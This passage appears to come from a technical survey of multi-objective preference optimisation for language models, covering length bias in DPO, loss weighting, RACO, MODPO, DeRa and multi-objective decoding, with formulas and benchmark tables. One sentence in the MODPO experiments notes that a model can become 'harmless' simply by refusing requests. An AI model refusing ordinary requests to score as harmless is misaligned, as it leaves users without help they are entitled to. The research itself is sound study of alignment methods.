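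To see how often sampling matters outside constructed examples, they estimated rewards from 1,519 questions in Pew opinion surveys. Changing how often each answer appeared in comparisons could change the Borda ranking for 306 questions (about 20%) and the top answer for 136.

In *Distortion of AI Alignment*, Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025) measure how much users can lose from this by the worst-case ratio of the best achievable average utility to the average utility of the trained policy. Some loss is unavoidable when each person supplies only one comparison. When training also limits the KL divergence, the ratio for RLHF and DPO can grow exponentially with how sharply people's choices follow their utilities. The ratio grows only linearly for Nash learning from human feedback, which looks for a policy that no permitted rival beats in a head-to-head vote. By contrast, *Open Problems in Differentiable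 Social Choice* (2026) notes that Borda count can pass over an option that would beat every other one head to head.

Collecting more anonymous labels will not help, because Shirali and colleagues prove that no method can learn the ranking by average reward from such labels alone. Developers can instead record which objective each label concerns, train one reward model per objective, add their scores, weighted by the chosen w, then relabel the pairs and run ordinary DPO. Shirali and colleagues recommend this approach for user types.

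If relabelling always marks the response with the higher total as preferred, the label is the same whether that response leads by 0.1 or by 5, and the size of the lead is lost. Drawing each label at random, with the probability that the Bradley-Terry model gives for the gap between the totals, preserves that information.

### Length as an unintended objective

Developers can also set a balance without knowing it, and length is the best-documented case. *Disentangling Length from Quality in Direct Preference Optimization* (Park et al., 2024) reports that preferred responses in the HH-RLHF data averaged 79.6 tokens and rejected ones 75.7. In a dataset of Reddit summaries, the averages were 37.9 and 35.2. After DPO on these data, a 2.8-billion-parameter model gave answers about twice as long as those in the data.

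A gap of 5–8% in the data does not obviously explain a doubling of response length. Park and colleagues found that the implicit reward had little or no correlation with length on responses from the training data. On the trained model's own, longer answers, length explained 30–46% of the reward's variance. The model had moved into a range of lengths that the preference pairs hardly covered, where the reward kept rising with length.

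Their correction subtracts a penalty of α per token from the reward and repeats the DPO derivation. The loss for one pair becomes

$$-\log \sigma\big(\beta m + \alpha\,(|y^+| - |y^-|)\big)$$

where |y| is the number of tokens in y. Suppose α is 0.01 and one response is 50 tokens longer than the other. The length term is then 0.5. If annotators choose the longer response 62% of the time, the log-odds are also 0.5, so length accounts for the whole preference and the best margin m is zero. When annotators prefer the shorter response, the term is negative and the pair has more influence.

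Raising β also shortens answers, by keeping the policy near the reference model, but it lowers their quality. Penalised runs with a lower β matched the average length of ordinary DPO at β = 0.5, and their win rates were nearly 20% higher on HH-RLHF and nearly 15% higher on the summaries. GPT-4 judged the answers and tends to favour long ones, so its bias probably disadvantaged the penalised models.

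The correction has been less effective elsewhere. *Debiasing Online Preference Learning via Preference Feature Preservation* (2025) applied it to DPO over several rounds with new pairs in each, and average length fell only from 1,709 to 1,613. Another approach divides each response's log ratio by the response's length. *Limite 1B* (2026) uses this approach because a summed log ratio lets the margin grow with the number of tokens. But in *Token-weighted Direct Preference Optimization with Attention* (2026), adding length normalisation to a variant of DPO significantly hurt scores on two of the benchmarks, perhaps because it also reduced the effective β.

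All these corrections assume that some of the preference for length is a mistake. Ferrara, Rumi and Bonchi (2026) show in *BA-DPO* that it is impossible to tell from the labels whether this is true. Their method gives each annotator a bias term for a chosen attribute, such as being much longer than the alternative, and trains these terms along with the policy. Adding a constant to the reward for long answers and subtracting it from every annotator's bias leaves all the predicted votes unchanged, so the data would look the same whether people valued length or were merely swayed by it.

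The developer must therefore choose how often the attribute should appear. Ferrara and colleagues' method keeps the reference model's rate by default, but a developer can set a target instead. On MultiPref, a dataset with 227 identified annotators, it removed about half of the increase in length caused by DPO without lowering judged quality. Like α, the target takes effect through training, so a user who later wants shorter answers cannot change it.

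### Weighting the losses

With a separate dataset for each objective, a developer can keep the labels apart and weight the DPO losses instead:

$$L_w = \sum_{i=1}^{n} w_i\, L_i$$

L_i is the average DPO loss on the labels for objective i. This sum applies the weights after the logarithm and the sigmoid σ, unlike the similar-looking weighted sum of rewards at the start of the DPO derivation. When the datasets contain the same pairs, multiplying the helpfulness loss by 0.7 and the harmlessness loss by 0.3 is equivalent to pooling the labels 70/30. The gap for A against C is again 0.63.

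Many datasets have only one label per objective for each pair, so they also don't record the size of the disagreement. If the two labels conflict, a model that can fit the pair exactly minimizes the loss at a gap of log(w₁/w₂). For w = (0.7, 0.3), the gap is 0.85 whether the helpful answer is slightly risky or lethal.

When two objectives give a pair opposite labels, their loss gradients point in opposite directions during training. At the start, m is zero and the gradients are equal in size, so with equal trade-off weights they cancel and the pair contributes nothing to the update. With w = (0.8, 0.2), the pair's initial update follows the first objective at 60% of its usual size.

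Pairs with conflicting labels can make up most of a dataset. Chen, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Reward-free Alignment for Conflicting Objectives*, built a dataset of 92,858 pairs of Reddit summaries. Human annotators provided the quality label for each pair, and the conciseness label went to the shorter summary. The two labels were opposite in 60% of pairs, meaning that annotators judged the longer summary better.

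Their method, RACO, changes how training combines the gradients. At each step it:

1. computes a separate gradient for each objective and their weighted sum;
2. looks near the weighted sum for a direction that does more for the objective that would otherwise gain least;
3. caps each objective's part in this correction at its trade-off weight, then updates the model.

The cap was added because the original technique, borrowed from multi-task learning, tended to overcompensate. With w = (0.8, 0.2), it gave the less important objective a large role in the correction, which shifted the balance away from the one requested.

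On the summaries, RACO gave the best front for both models tested, Qwen3-4B and Llama-3.1-8B, across five settings of w. With a trade-off weight of 0.8 on quality, ordinary loss weighting improved the Llama model's quality, but only RACO improved conciseness as well. The safety results were more mixed. GPT-5.1 compared RACO's answers with those of two baselines on four models. At a trade-off weight of 0.8 on helpfulness, RACO won between 53% and 77% of the comparisons. At 0.5 and 0.2, its win rate fell below 50% against at least one baseline on two of the models.

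RACO does not change what w means. Chen and colleagues prove that any point the method converges to is a critical point of L_w, the same weighted loss as before. RACO may improve the path training takes, but the resulting model still reflects weighted votes rather than weighted rewards.

### Multi-Objective DPO

Multi-Objective DPO (MODPO), the extension of DPO by Zhou and colleagues, does aim at the weighted sum of rewards. Call the objective that supplies the preference labels k. The derivation starts with the DPO identity for the total reward:

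$$\sum_{i=1}^{n} w_i r_i(x,y) = \beta \log \frac{\pi_w(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)} + \beta \log Z(x)$$

Here π_w is the best policy for the trade-off weights w. The labels for objective k depend only on r_k, so the next step is to solve for it:

$$r_k(x,y) = \frac{1}{w_k}\Big[\beta \log \frac{\pi_w(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)} + \beta \log Z(x) - \sum_{i \neq k} w_i r_i(x,y)\Big]$$

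Substituting this into the Bradley-Terry model cancels Z(x), as in DPO, and gives the loss for one pair:

$$\ell_{\text{MODPO}} = -\log \sigma\Big(\frac{\beta}{w_k}\, m - \frac{1}{w_k} \sum_{i \neq k} w_i \big[r_i(x,y^+) - r_i(x,y^-)\big]\Big)$$

The factor β/w_k replaces DPO's β because the policy's log ratio now represents the total reward, of which objective k supplies only a part. Dividing by w_k puts the total back on the scale of the labels. The sum on the right, which DPO lacks, is the margin term. It measures how much better or worse the preferred response is on all the other objectives, and subtracting it leaves the difference on objective k, which the labels for k should reflect.

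Suppose the labels for A and C concern helpfulness and w is (0.7, 0.3). The helpfulness gap is 2, so the expression inside σ should equal 2. A scores 2 lower than C on harmlessness, so the margin term is −0.6/0.7, or about −0.86. Solving m/0.7 + 0.86 = 2 gives m = 0.8, the weighted sum that pooling failed to produce. At w = (0.2, 0.8), the equation is 5m + 8 = 2, so m is −1.2. The policy then learns to favour the safe response C even though most of its training labels favour A.

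Park and colleagues' length penalty has the same form. If the second reward is minus the number of tokens, the margin term reproduces their correction with α = w₂/w₁, and β/w₁ replaces β.

#### Why the optimum matches RLHF

Zhou and colleagues prove that when a fixed function of the prompt and response, here the margin term, is subtracted, each possible r_k still has a policy that represents it, up to a shift for each prompt. With enough labels and correct margin rewards, the policy that minimises the loss is therefore the one that maximises the weighted reward minus the KL penalty, the same objective as in multi-objective RLHF.

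The match depends on how accurate the reward models are. If the harmlessness model's scores are twice as large as they should be, MODPO effectively gives harmlessness twice the intended weight. The theorem also assumes that a weighted sum describes what people want, which Zhou and colleagues list as a limitation.

#### The experiments

For safety, Zhou and colleagues used their 10,000 BeaverTails examples and a reproduction of Alpaca-7B, an early instruction-following model. They first trained a model on harmlessness with ordinary DPO and used its implicit reward for the margin. They then trained on the helpfulness labels at each value of w. The MODPO loss would divide by zero if helpfulness had zero weight, so they used the harmlessness model for that endpoint.

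The main comparison used two public reward models instead of human judges, first to relabel the data and later to score the results. At β = 0.1, MODPO's front was at least as good as that of multi-objective RLHF, with similar KL divergence. At β = 0.5, its lead was larger but came with slightly more divergence. MODPO tended to do better on helpfulness and RLHF slightly better on harmlessness, perhaps because a model can become harmless simply by refusing requests, a strategy that is easy to learn through reinforcement learning.

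MODPO also beat loss weighting and merged DPO models at both values of β. Zhou and colleagues suggest that learning from two noisy sets of labels at once hinders loss weighting. Another possible explanation is that votes differ from rewards, so loss weighting would aim at a different balance even with clean labels. With the original human labels, MODPO again had a better front than RLHF, this time with GPT-3.5 judging helpfulness, GPT-4 judging harmlessness, and no people evaluating the outputs.

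The second task was to answer questions at length from a Wikipedia passage. Zhou and colleagues paired overall human preference with either relevance, factuality or completeness, and took the margin rewards from existing public models. MODPO beat RLHF on all three combinations at similar KL divergence. This evidence is weaker than the BeaverTails result because the reward models that guided training also scored the answers. When factuality or completeness had the most weight, some models learned to copy sentences straight from the passage. Copying satisfies both measures but may not be what a user wants.

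MODPO can work even when none of the objectives has preference pairs, by using randomly labeled pairs instead. Random labels express no preference, so the margin rewards alone guide the policy. Zhou and colleagues used this method in one of two tests with three objectives, where MODPO's fronts again beat RLHF's.

#### The threefold saving

Multi-objective RLHF took about three and a half times as many GPU hours per model as MODPO on both tasks. MODPO takes less compute because, like ordinary DPO, it avoids reinforcement learning.

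Zhou and colleagues train MODPO's margin reward models once and reuse them for every trade-off weight w, which appears in the loss only as a multiplier. This contradicts Chen and colleagues' claim that MODPO needs separate reward models for different weights. Zhou and colleagues do have to retrain the policy for each w.

### One model for each setting

A trained MODPO policy has no input for w, so, like an ordinary DPO policy, it offers no way to adjust the trade-off at inference time. RACO and loss weighting also need a new training run for each w.

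A developer could still train many policies and let users choose among them. Zhou and colleagues propose exactly this, and for two objectives it is feasible: steps of 0.1 require 11 models. For n objectives, the number of ways to divide ten steps of 0.1 among them is

$$\binom{n+9}{n-1}$$

Three objectives require 66 models, and four require 286. If every objective has a weight of at least 0.1, three objectives require 36. Training the 66 models would take about 620 GPU hours at the question-answering rate of 9.4 GPU hours per model. RLHF would take about 2,240, at 34.0 per model. These rates are for 7-billion-parameter models trained with LoRA, which adjusts a small set of added parameters and leaves the rest frozen.

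LoRA makes storage manageable because all 66 policies can share one base model. The service would then have a working control with fixed steps, but a setting between those steps would need another training run. Adding a fourth objective would require 220 more models, and updating the base model would require retraining the whole collection.

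## Changing how strongly a finished DPO model follows its training

Like w, β is fixed during training, but a developer who has kept the reference model can approximate the effect of other values of β without retraining. Liu, Guo and colleagues (2024) call this technique DeRa in *Decoding-time Realignment of Language Models*. With only one trained DPO model, DeRa can adjust only how far that model departs from its reference model.

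### From one β to the others

For a reward r, the best policy at a given β is proportional to π_ref(y|x) e^{r(x,y)/β}. Suppose a developer trained at β and now wants the policy that β/λ would have produced, where λ is the strength setting. Putting β/λ into the formula multiplies the exponent by λ:

$$\pi^*_{\beta/\lambda}(y \mid x) \propto \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\, \big[e^{r(x,y)/\beta}\big]^{\lambda}$$

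As in the DPO derivation, the ratio of the two models' probabilities can stand in for e^{r/β}, which gives

$$\pi^*_{\beta/\lambda}(y \mid x) \propto \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x) \left[\frac{\pi^*_\beta(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)}\right]^{\lambda} = \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)^{1-\lambda}\; \pi^*_\beta(y \mid x)^{\lambda}$$

This is a geometric mixture, which multiplies powers of the two probabilities instead of averaging them. It equals the reference model at λ = 0 and the trained model at λ = 1. Values in between interpolate between the two models, and values above 1 extrapolate to policies further from the reference model than the trained model is. For a model trained at β = 0.1, setting λ to 0.5 approximates training at β = 0.2, and setting it to 2 approximates training at β = 0.05.

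The formula relates ideal policies, which real training runs do not always reach. β multiplies the gradient of the DPO loss, so a small β also makes the updates small. Kruzhilov (2026), in *Disentangling Optimization Scale from Preference Scale in DPO*, trained a 4-billion-parameter Qwen model at several values of β with the same learning rate and a plain form of gradient descent. The KL divergence from the reference model was 0.54 per token at β = 0.01 and peaked at 0.83 at β = 0.002, but at the smallest β, 0.0005, the model barely changed. Common optimizers such as AdamW partly hide this effect until β is very small. λ avoids the problem because it rescales a change that training has already made. Since retraining at a small β can fall short of the ideal policy, a model retrained at β/λ is an imperfect standard for judging DeRa.

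### Mixing the two models' logits

Computing the exact mixture requires a sum over every possible response, and this sum doesn't cancel as it does in DPO's training loss. Liu and colleagues therefore apply the mixture one token at a time.

At each step, a language model computes a score, or logit, for every token in its vocabulary. The softmax function exponentiates these logits and divides by their sum to produce probabilities. A logit is thus a log probability plus a constant, and multiplying powers of two probabilities amounts to adding multiples of their logits. If h_t and h_t^ref are the two models' logits at step t, the mixed probabilities are

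$$p_t = \text{softmax}\big(\lambda\, h_t + (1-\lambda)\, h_t^{\text{ref}}\big)$$

Generation then works as follows:

1. Run both models on the prompt and the response so far.
2. Multiply the DPO model's logits by λ and the reference model's by 1 − λ, then add them.
3. Apply softmax and draw the next token.
4. Append the token and repeat until the response ends.

Suppose the reference model gives two tokens equal logits and the DPO model gives the first token a logit 1 higher than the second. If these are the only candidates, the first token's probability is 62% at λ = 0.5, 73% at λ = 1 and 88% at λ = 2. λ can differ between users or prompts, and can change partway through a conversation.

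### The error from working token by token

Suppose a model can write only four two-token responses: aa, ab, ba and bb. The reference model gives each a probability of 0.25. The reward is ln 4 for aa and zero for the others, and β is 1. The trained policy then gives aa four times the probability of any other response.

| Response | Reference model | Trained model, λ = 1 | Exact mixture, λ = 2 | Token-level mixture, λ = 2 |
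|---|---|---|---|---|
| aa | 0.250 | 0.571 | 0.842 | 0.811 |
| ab | 0.250 | 0.143 | 0.053 | 0.051 |
| ba | 0.250 | 0.143 | 0.053 | 0.069 |
| bb | 0.250 | 0.143 | 0.053 | 0.069 |

The whole error comes from the first token. The exact mixture squares each response's relative probability and then adds the results, which gives 4² + 1² = 17 for *a* and 1² + 1² = 2 for *b*. The token-level version adds before squaring, which gives (4 + 1)² = 25 for *a* and (1 + 1)² = 4 for *b*. The probability that the first token is *a* is therefore 0.895 under the exact mixture and 0.862 under the token-level version. After *a*, both versions choose a second *a* with probability 16/17.

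The reference model is uniform here, so it has no effect on the mixture, and λ = 2 is equivalent to sampling the trained model at a temperature of one half. In *Reasoning with Sampling*, Karan and Du (2025) prove that lowering the temperature is different from raising the probability of whole responses to a power. They observe that lowering the temperature token by token favours tokens with many mediocre continuations over tokens with a few very good ones.

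The token-level version can reverse which first token is more likely. If the trained model gives the sequences "aa", "ab", "ba" and "bb" probabilities of 0.46, 0.02, 0.26 and 0.26, the exact mixture at λ = 2 starts with "a" 61% of the time, but the token-level version does so only 46% of the time.

With real text the gap can be large. Chan, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Ensembling Language Models with Sequential Monte Carlo*, multiplied GPT-2's probabilities under two prompts, "My favorite physicist is" and "My favorite author is", to find people who were both physicists and authors. They scored 200 completions this way and compared the scores with GPT-2's probabilities under a prompt asking for a physicist and author. The correlation was 0.958 when they multiplied the probabilities of whole completions, but 0.090 when they multiplied token by token. The token-level product gave too much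 probability to "a great guy" and too little to "Carl Sagan". The two prompts favor different completions, so this is probably a harsher test than mixing a DPO model with its own reference model.

More computation can reduce the error. Chan and colleagues extend many partial responses in parallel, repeatedly copying those to which the exact mixture gives more weight and dropping others. Karan and Du repeatedly rewrite parts of a response and accept or reject each change. *Scalable Power Sampling* (2026) uses an approximation that avoids this repeated rewriting and takes less computation. DeRa makes no such correction, so its accuracy has to be tested by experiment.

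### How closely DeRa matches retraining

Most of the direct comparisons with retrained models used reinforcement learning. In a toy task, Liu and colleagues used PPO to train T5-small, a small language model, to write summaries of 40 to 50 tokens. The reward was 0 inside that range and −1 outside it. At each λ, DeRa got about the same reward as a model retrained at the corresponding β, with a similar distribution of summary lengths. As the length reward rose, the summaries got worse under both methods.

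The main test used summaries of Reddit posts. Liu and colleagues trained the larger T5-Large with a policy gradient method, a form of reinforcement learning, at β = 0.1. They tried λ at 0.5, 2/3, 1, 2, 5 and 10, and retrained a model at the β equivalent to each λ. PaLM 2, a Google language model, judged summaries of 1,000 test posts. DeRa's win rates followed those of the retrained models closely, even above λ = 1, and results from both methods indicated that a λ above 1 would improve on the original model.

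When they repeated the experiment with DPO, also at β = 0.1, DeRa's results again correlated with those from retraining, but DeRa worked best with a λ below 1. The same β had left the earlier model too close to the reference model and the DPO model too far from it.

Another measure was less favourable to DeRa at high λ. Liu and colleagues checked how often each model assigned a higher average log probability per token to the summary people preferred than to the rejected one. DeRa and retraining gave similar results at low λ, but the gap widened as λ rose. A judge's win rate can therefore miss differences between the output distributions of DeRa and a retrained model.

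For a general chat model, they used Zephyr-7B, which its developers trained with DPO at β = 0.1. They varied λ from 0 to 2 in steps of 0.2 and had GPT-4 rate the answers from 1 to 10 on MT-Bench, a set of conversational questions. The original setting, λ = 1, was close to the best, but the score at λ = 0.5 was nearly as high. This suggested that a model closer to the reference model might chat almost as well and keep more of its other abilities, so they retrained Zephyr at the equivalent β of 0.2.

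| Zephyr-7B version | MT-Bench | GSM8K, school mathematics | TruthfulQA, avoiding common falsehoods |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reference model | – | 36.5% | 43.6% |
| Original, β = 0.1 | 7.37 | 12.7% | 57.5% |
| Retrained, β = 0.2 | 7.23 | 30.0% | 54.7% |

The retrained model recovered most of the lost mathematics performance but did slightly worse in conversation. DeRa identified a promising β before the retraining, but the mathematics scores come from the retrained model, so they do not show that DeRa at λ = 0.5 would have recovered as much.

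#### Incoherence at high λ

Liu and colleagues also asked Zephyr how to make a fake credit card. At λ = 0 it gave instructions. At λ = 1/6 it declined to endorse crime but offered a general overview, and at λ = 1 it strongly advised against it. At λ = 10 it still warned the user, but words ran together and the grammar broke down.

The results were similar for a PaLM 2 model trained by reinforcement learning to rewrite lists of arguments as prose without adding anything. It invented extra claims at very low λ and did well at λ = 2. At λ = 5 it copied the arguments word for word and inserted stray text, probably because extrapolation multiplies every difference between the two sets of logits, including noise.

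The usable limit on λ varies between models. A λ of 10 still produced useful Reddit summaries, while *DeRaDiff* (2026), which adapts the method to image generators, reports that values between 0 and 1 were the most stable and performed best.

### Reducing the cost of two models

DeRa runs both models for every token, which roughly doubles the time and memory generation takes. The reference model may also be unavailable. *Weak-to-Strong Extrapolation Expedites Alignment* (Zheng, Wang and colleagues, 2024) reports that the developers of Llama 3, Gemma and Qwen had released the final models but not the SFT versions they started from.

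*Speculative Ensemble* (Fu, Jiang and colleagues, 2025) can recover some of this time by having one model draft several tokens and the other check them in a single pass, with an acceptance rule that leaves the mixed distribution unchanged. This made contrastive decoding 1.11 to 2.23 times as fast. Contrastive decoding subtracts a multiple of one model's logits from another's, much as DeRa does above λ = 1. Both models still have to be in memory.

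Mixing the parameters instead of the logits avoids running a second model. Zheng and colleagues start from the trained model and move its parameters further in the direction that training took them:

$$\theta_{\text{new}} = \theta_{\text{trained}} + \alpha\,(\theta_{\text{trained}} - \theta_{\text{ref}})$$

This corresponds roughly to λ = 1 + α. With α no higher than 0.5, it improved all twelve DPO and RLHF models tested on AlpacaEval 2.0, a benchmark in which a language model compares answers. The win rate of the DPO-trained Tülu 2 70B, for example, rose from 15.4% to 23.0%. In Liu and colleagues' test on Zephyr, however, mixing parameters scored worse than mixing logits. Mixing parameters also requires a service to build a new set of parameters for each setting it offers.

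In *Flexible Realignment of Language Models*, Zhu, Xie and colleagues (2025) offer two ways to reduce the computation. Training-time realignment picks one λ and trains a single model to reproduce the mixed token probabilities. They tested it on a 1.5-billion-parameter reasoning model and a version that other developers had improved with about 3,800 GPU hours of reinforcement learning. After 200 training steps at λ = 1.5, the new model solved 41% of the problems from a 2024 mathematics competition, compared with 37.5% for the improved version, and wrote slightly shorter answers. Generation takes no more compute than for any single model, but λ is again fixed after training.

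Inference-time realignment, or InRa, keeps λ adjustable. Zhu and colleagues copy the model's bottom layer and insert the copy before the original layers, initialized to pass its input through unchanged. They then train only this added layer, for example with DPO. During generation, the model processes the text once with the added layer and once without it, then mixes the two sets of logits using λ. For a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model, this reduced the number of trained parameters from 7.3 billion to 222 million and the training time from 3 hours 35 minutes to 50 minutes.

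| Arena-Hard win rate | Llama-3.1-8B | Qwen2.5-7B |
|---|---|---|
| SFT model | 3.6% | 8.3% |
| Ordinary DPO | 26.2% | 45.5% |
| DeRa, λ = 2 | 36.3% | 58.0% |
| InRa, λ = 1 | 24.4% | 45.1% |
| InRa, λ = 2 | 34.3% | 50.3% |

Arena-Hard is a set of difficult user requests, and another Qwen model judged the answers. InRa roughly matched ordinary DPO at λ = 1 but fell short of DeRa at λ = 2. It avoids keeping a second full model in memory, but the text still goes through most of the layers twice. The key-value cache, which stores intermediate results for earlier tokens, doubles in size, and the model serves fewer requests in a given time. InRa also has to be included in training, so it cannot make an existing DPO model adjustable without more training.

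### Why λ cannot rebalance objectives

In the earlier example, A is helpful but risky, C is safe but useless, and B does fairly well on both. The developer trained with w = (0.5, 0.5) and β = 1 and now varies λ.

| Policy | A | B | C | Ratio of A to C | Average helpfulness | Average harmlessness |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| λ = 0, reference model | 0.400 | 0.400 | 0.200 | 2.0 | 1.20 | 1.00 |
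| λ = 1, trained model | 0.359 | 0.461 | 0.180 | 2.0 | 1.18 | 1.05 |
| λ = 2 | 0.318 | 0.524 | 0.159 | 2.0 | 1.16 | 1.10 |
| λ = 10 | 0.073 | 0.890 | 0.037 | 2.0 | 1.04 | 1.41 |
| Best policy for w = (0.8, 0.2) | 0.569 | 0.345 | 0.086 | 6.6 | 1.48 | 0.69 |

Under the exact mixture, the ratio between two responses is

$$\frac{\pi_\lambda(A)}{\pi_\lambda(C)} = \frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}(A)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(C)}\; e^{\lambda\,[\hat r(A) - \hat r(C)]/\beta}$$

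A and C have equal implicit rewards, so the ratio stays at 2 for every λ, as it did for every β. Weights of w = (0.8, 0.2) require a ratio of about 6.6. In longer responses, the token-level approximation can change the ratio, but that change is an error unrelated to w.

The last two columns of the table could mislead someone testing the control. As λ rises, helpfulness falls and harmlessness improves, which looks like a trade-off setting at work. The general rule for the exact mixture is

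$$\frac{d}{d\lambda}\,\mathbb{E}[r_i] = \frac{1}{\beta}\,\mathrm{Cov}(r_i, r)$$

The covariance, taken over the responses at the current λ, is positive when responses that score well on objective i also tend to have a high total reward r. The covariance of r with itself is never negative, so raising λ never lowers the average total reward. In this example, helpfulness has a slightly negative covariance with r, so average helpfulness falls as λ rises. With other rewards it could rise, and the developer cannot tell from the finished model alone which will happen. λ therefore lets the developer control the total reward at inference time, but not any single objective.

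Zhu and colleagues' results for Qwen2.5-7B with InRa show several qualities changing together.

| λ | Arena-Hard win rate | MT-Bench, second turn | GSM8K | TruthfulQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 8.3% | 7.01 | 82.2% | 56.4% |
| 0.5 | 30.5% | 7.53 | 77.8% | 57.3% |
| 1 | 45.1% | 6.70 | 72.7% | 58.4% |
| 1.5 | 50.8% | 5.94 | 69.0% | 59.6% |
| 2 | 50.3% | 5.58 | 65.5% | 61.1% |

A user can choose a row but cannot combine the top row's mathematics score with the bottom row's truthfulness score. The pattern also depends on the model. On Llama-3.1-8B, the mathematics score rose from 57.0% at λ = 0 to 60.7% at λ = 1, then fell to 54.7% at λ = 2. Training's side effects grow along with its intended effects. Zheng and colleagues found that extrapolating some of their DPO models made the answers much longer without a lasting gain in reward, probably because those models had learned to favour length.

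Adjusting this one parameter can still be useful. Zhu and colleagues suspect that the second-turn scores fell because the preference pairs contained only single-turn conversations. Using λ = 2 for the first answer and 0.3 for the second raised the second-turn score from 5.58 to 7.71.

The path also suits qualities on which the two models differ, such as variety. Wang, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Optimizing Diversity and Quality through Base-Aligned Model Collaboration*, sampled ten answers per prompt from the pre-trained Llama-3-8B and from its assistant version. The pre-trained model gave about eight distinct answers and the assistant fewer than three, but the assistant's answers were much better. Their method switches between the two models from word to word, with an adjustable threshold, and combined variety and quality better than the other inference-time methods they tested, including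 a mixture of the two models' predictions.

λ can also control a single objective if that objective was the only one in the preference pairs. With a model trained by DPO on harmlessness labels alone, raising λ strengthens the preference for harmless answers, at least until the text becomes incoherent. Adjusting helpfulness separately would take a second model trained on helpfulness, and a way to combine the two models' predictions.

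## Combining several models' predictions during generation

A developer with separate preference labels for each objective can run ordinary DPO once per objective, producing, for example, one model trained only for helpfulness and another only for harmlessness. During generation, both models predict the next token, and a formula combines their predictions using the user's trade-off weights. Shi and colleagues call this multi-objective decoding (MOD). MOD lets the user adjust the balance without further training, but every model has to run for every token.

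### Why the probabilities multiply

Suppose the models start from the same reference model and train at the same β. If each reaches the best policy for its own objective, the ratio π_i/π_ref is proportional to e^{r_i/β}. The best policy for the weighted total contains the same exponentials, each raised to its trade-off weight:

$$\pi_w(y \mid x) \propto \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x) \prod_{i=1}^{n} \left[\frac{\pi_i(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)}\right]^{w_i} = \prod_{i=1}^{n} \pi_i(y \mid x)^{w_i}$$

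The trade-off weights sum to 1, so the powers of π_ref cancel. The factors remain in separate single-objective models, so a user can still choose their exponents, which a single DPO model does not allow.

Here is the result for responses A, B and C, with β at 1.

| Policy | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness only | 0.697 | 0.256 | 0.047 |
| Harmlessness only | 0.109 | 0.488 | 0.403 |
| Geometric mixture, w = (0.5, 0.5) | 0.359 | 0.461 | 0.180 |
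| Geometric mixture, w = (0.8, 0.2) | 0.569 | 0.345 | 0.086 |
| Ordinary average of the two policies | 0.403 | 0.372 | 0.225 |

For equal trade-off weights, each response's unnormalized score is the square root of the product of its two probabilities. The scores are 0.276, 0.354 and 0.138, and dividing them by their sum gives the third row. Both mixtures match the policies that training on the weighted rewards would have produced. The ratio of A to C stayed at 2 for every λ, but it rises to 6.6 when w changes to (0.8, 0.2).

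Taking an ordinary average of the two models' probabilities is equivalent to picking one of the models at random for each response. It makes A the most likely answer, although B has the highest total reward. Multiplying them favours B because B has a reasonable probability under both models.

MOD also avoids the problem with pooled labels, at least in theory. Each model learns from labels for one objective, so its log ratio can represent that objective's reward. With w = (0.7, 0.3), the gap between A and C is the intended 0.8, and a severe harm counts in full instead of as a single vote. But a model can hardly learn a large gap from labels alone, because at a gap of 10 only about one label in 22,000 would favor the response with the lower reward.

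If the models trained at different values of β, the exponents need correcting. For a target β and models trained at β_i, the mixture becomes

$$\pi_w \propto \pi_{\text{ref}}^{\,1-\sum_i w_i \beta_i/\beta}\; \prod_{i=1}^{n} \pi_i^{\,w_i \beta_i/\beta}$$

If the harmlessness model was trained at half the target β, the uncorrected exponents would count harmlessness twice as much as the user requested. The corrected formula usually requires keeping the reference model in memory too. A service that has it loaded can offer the strength setting λ by multiplying every exponent on the single-objective models by λ and setting the exponent on π_ref so that all the exponents sum to 1. The user can then choose the balance between objectives and the distance from the reference model separately.

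### Penalties other than KL divergence

Shi and colleagues extend the result to f-divergences, a family of penalties that includes KL divergence. Each takes the ratio π/π_ref, applies a convex function f with f(1) = 0, and averages the result over the reference model's responses. Setting f(x) = x log x gives the usual KL penalty. If f′ is the derivative of f, the best policy for the weighted reward satisfies

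$$f'\!\left(\frac{\pi_w(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)}\right) = \sum_{i=1}^{n} w_i\, f'\!\left(\frac{\pi_i(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)}\right) - Z(x)$$

where Z(x) is whatever constant makes the probabilities sum to 1. With the KL penalty, f′(x) is log x + 1, so the formula averages logarithms and produces the geometric mixture above.

For most other penalties, dividing by a total at the end does not remove Z(x). Shi and colleagues therefore look instead for the response with the highest probability under the reference model among those whose weighted reward reaches some threshold. They prove that, for a suitable threshold, this response maximises the mixture formula with Z(x) left out. A greedy search builds the response one token at a time, which introduces the same kind of token-level error as DeRa. Because this procedure returns a single response instead of a distribution,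 they could not measure its KL divergence from the reference model, so they offered example outputs as evidence that it stayed close.

The proof requires f to be continuously differentiable and strongly convex on the positive numbers, with a derivative that is undefined at zero. This last condition makes f a barrier function. KL divergence in either direction and Jensen-Shannon divergence qualify, but total variation and chi-squared divergence do not.

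The barrier matters because, without any penalty, the best helpfulness policy always answers A and the best harmlessness policy always answers C. Neither gives B any probability, so there is no way to tell from the two policies that B is the best compromise. Shi and colleagues prove that, without a barrier, any method that combines only the finished policies can fall arbitrarily far short of the best weighted reward.

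They also bound how much performance falls when the models are imperfect. Suppose each model's log probability for every response is within ε of the ideal, and the KL divergence from the reference model to each policy, actual or ideal, is at most C. The mixture falls short of the best possible value of reward minus penalty by at most 2e^C ε. With ε at 0.1, the bound is 0.54 when C is 1 but about 30 when C is 5, so it is of little use for models that have moved far from the reference model.

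### How MOD performed

Shi and colleagues ran four main sets of experiments, only two of which used DPO models. The usual baseline was parameter merging, which averages the models' parameters into a single model.

| Task | Models combined | Training | MOD's result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reddit summaries | Two Llama-2-7B models, for quality and faithfulness | PPO | Front generally above parameter merging and multi-objective RLHF |
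| Helpful assistant | Three Llama-2-7B models, for helpfulness, harmlessness and humour | PPO | Better than parameter merging on every pair of objectives, behind multi-objective RLHF on harmlessness and humour |
| Safety | Two Alpaca-7B models, for better answers and safer answers | DPO | Front generally above parameter merging, slightly behind MODPO |
| Instruction following | Two 13B Tülu 2 models and a 7B coding model | DPO for the 13B models, SFT for the coding model | Better than the coding model on all four benchmarks at one setting of w |

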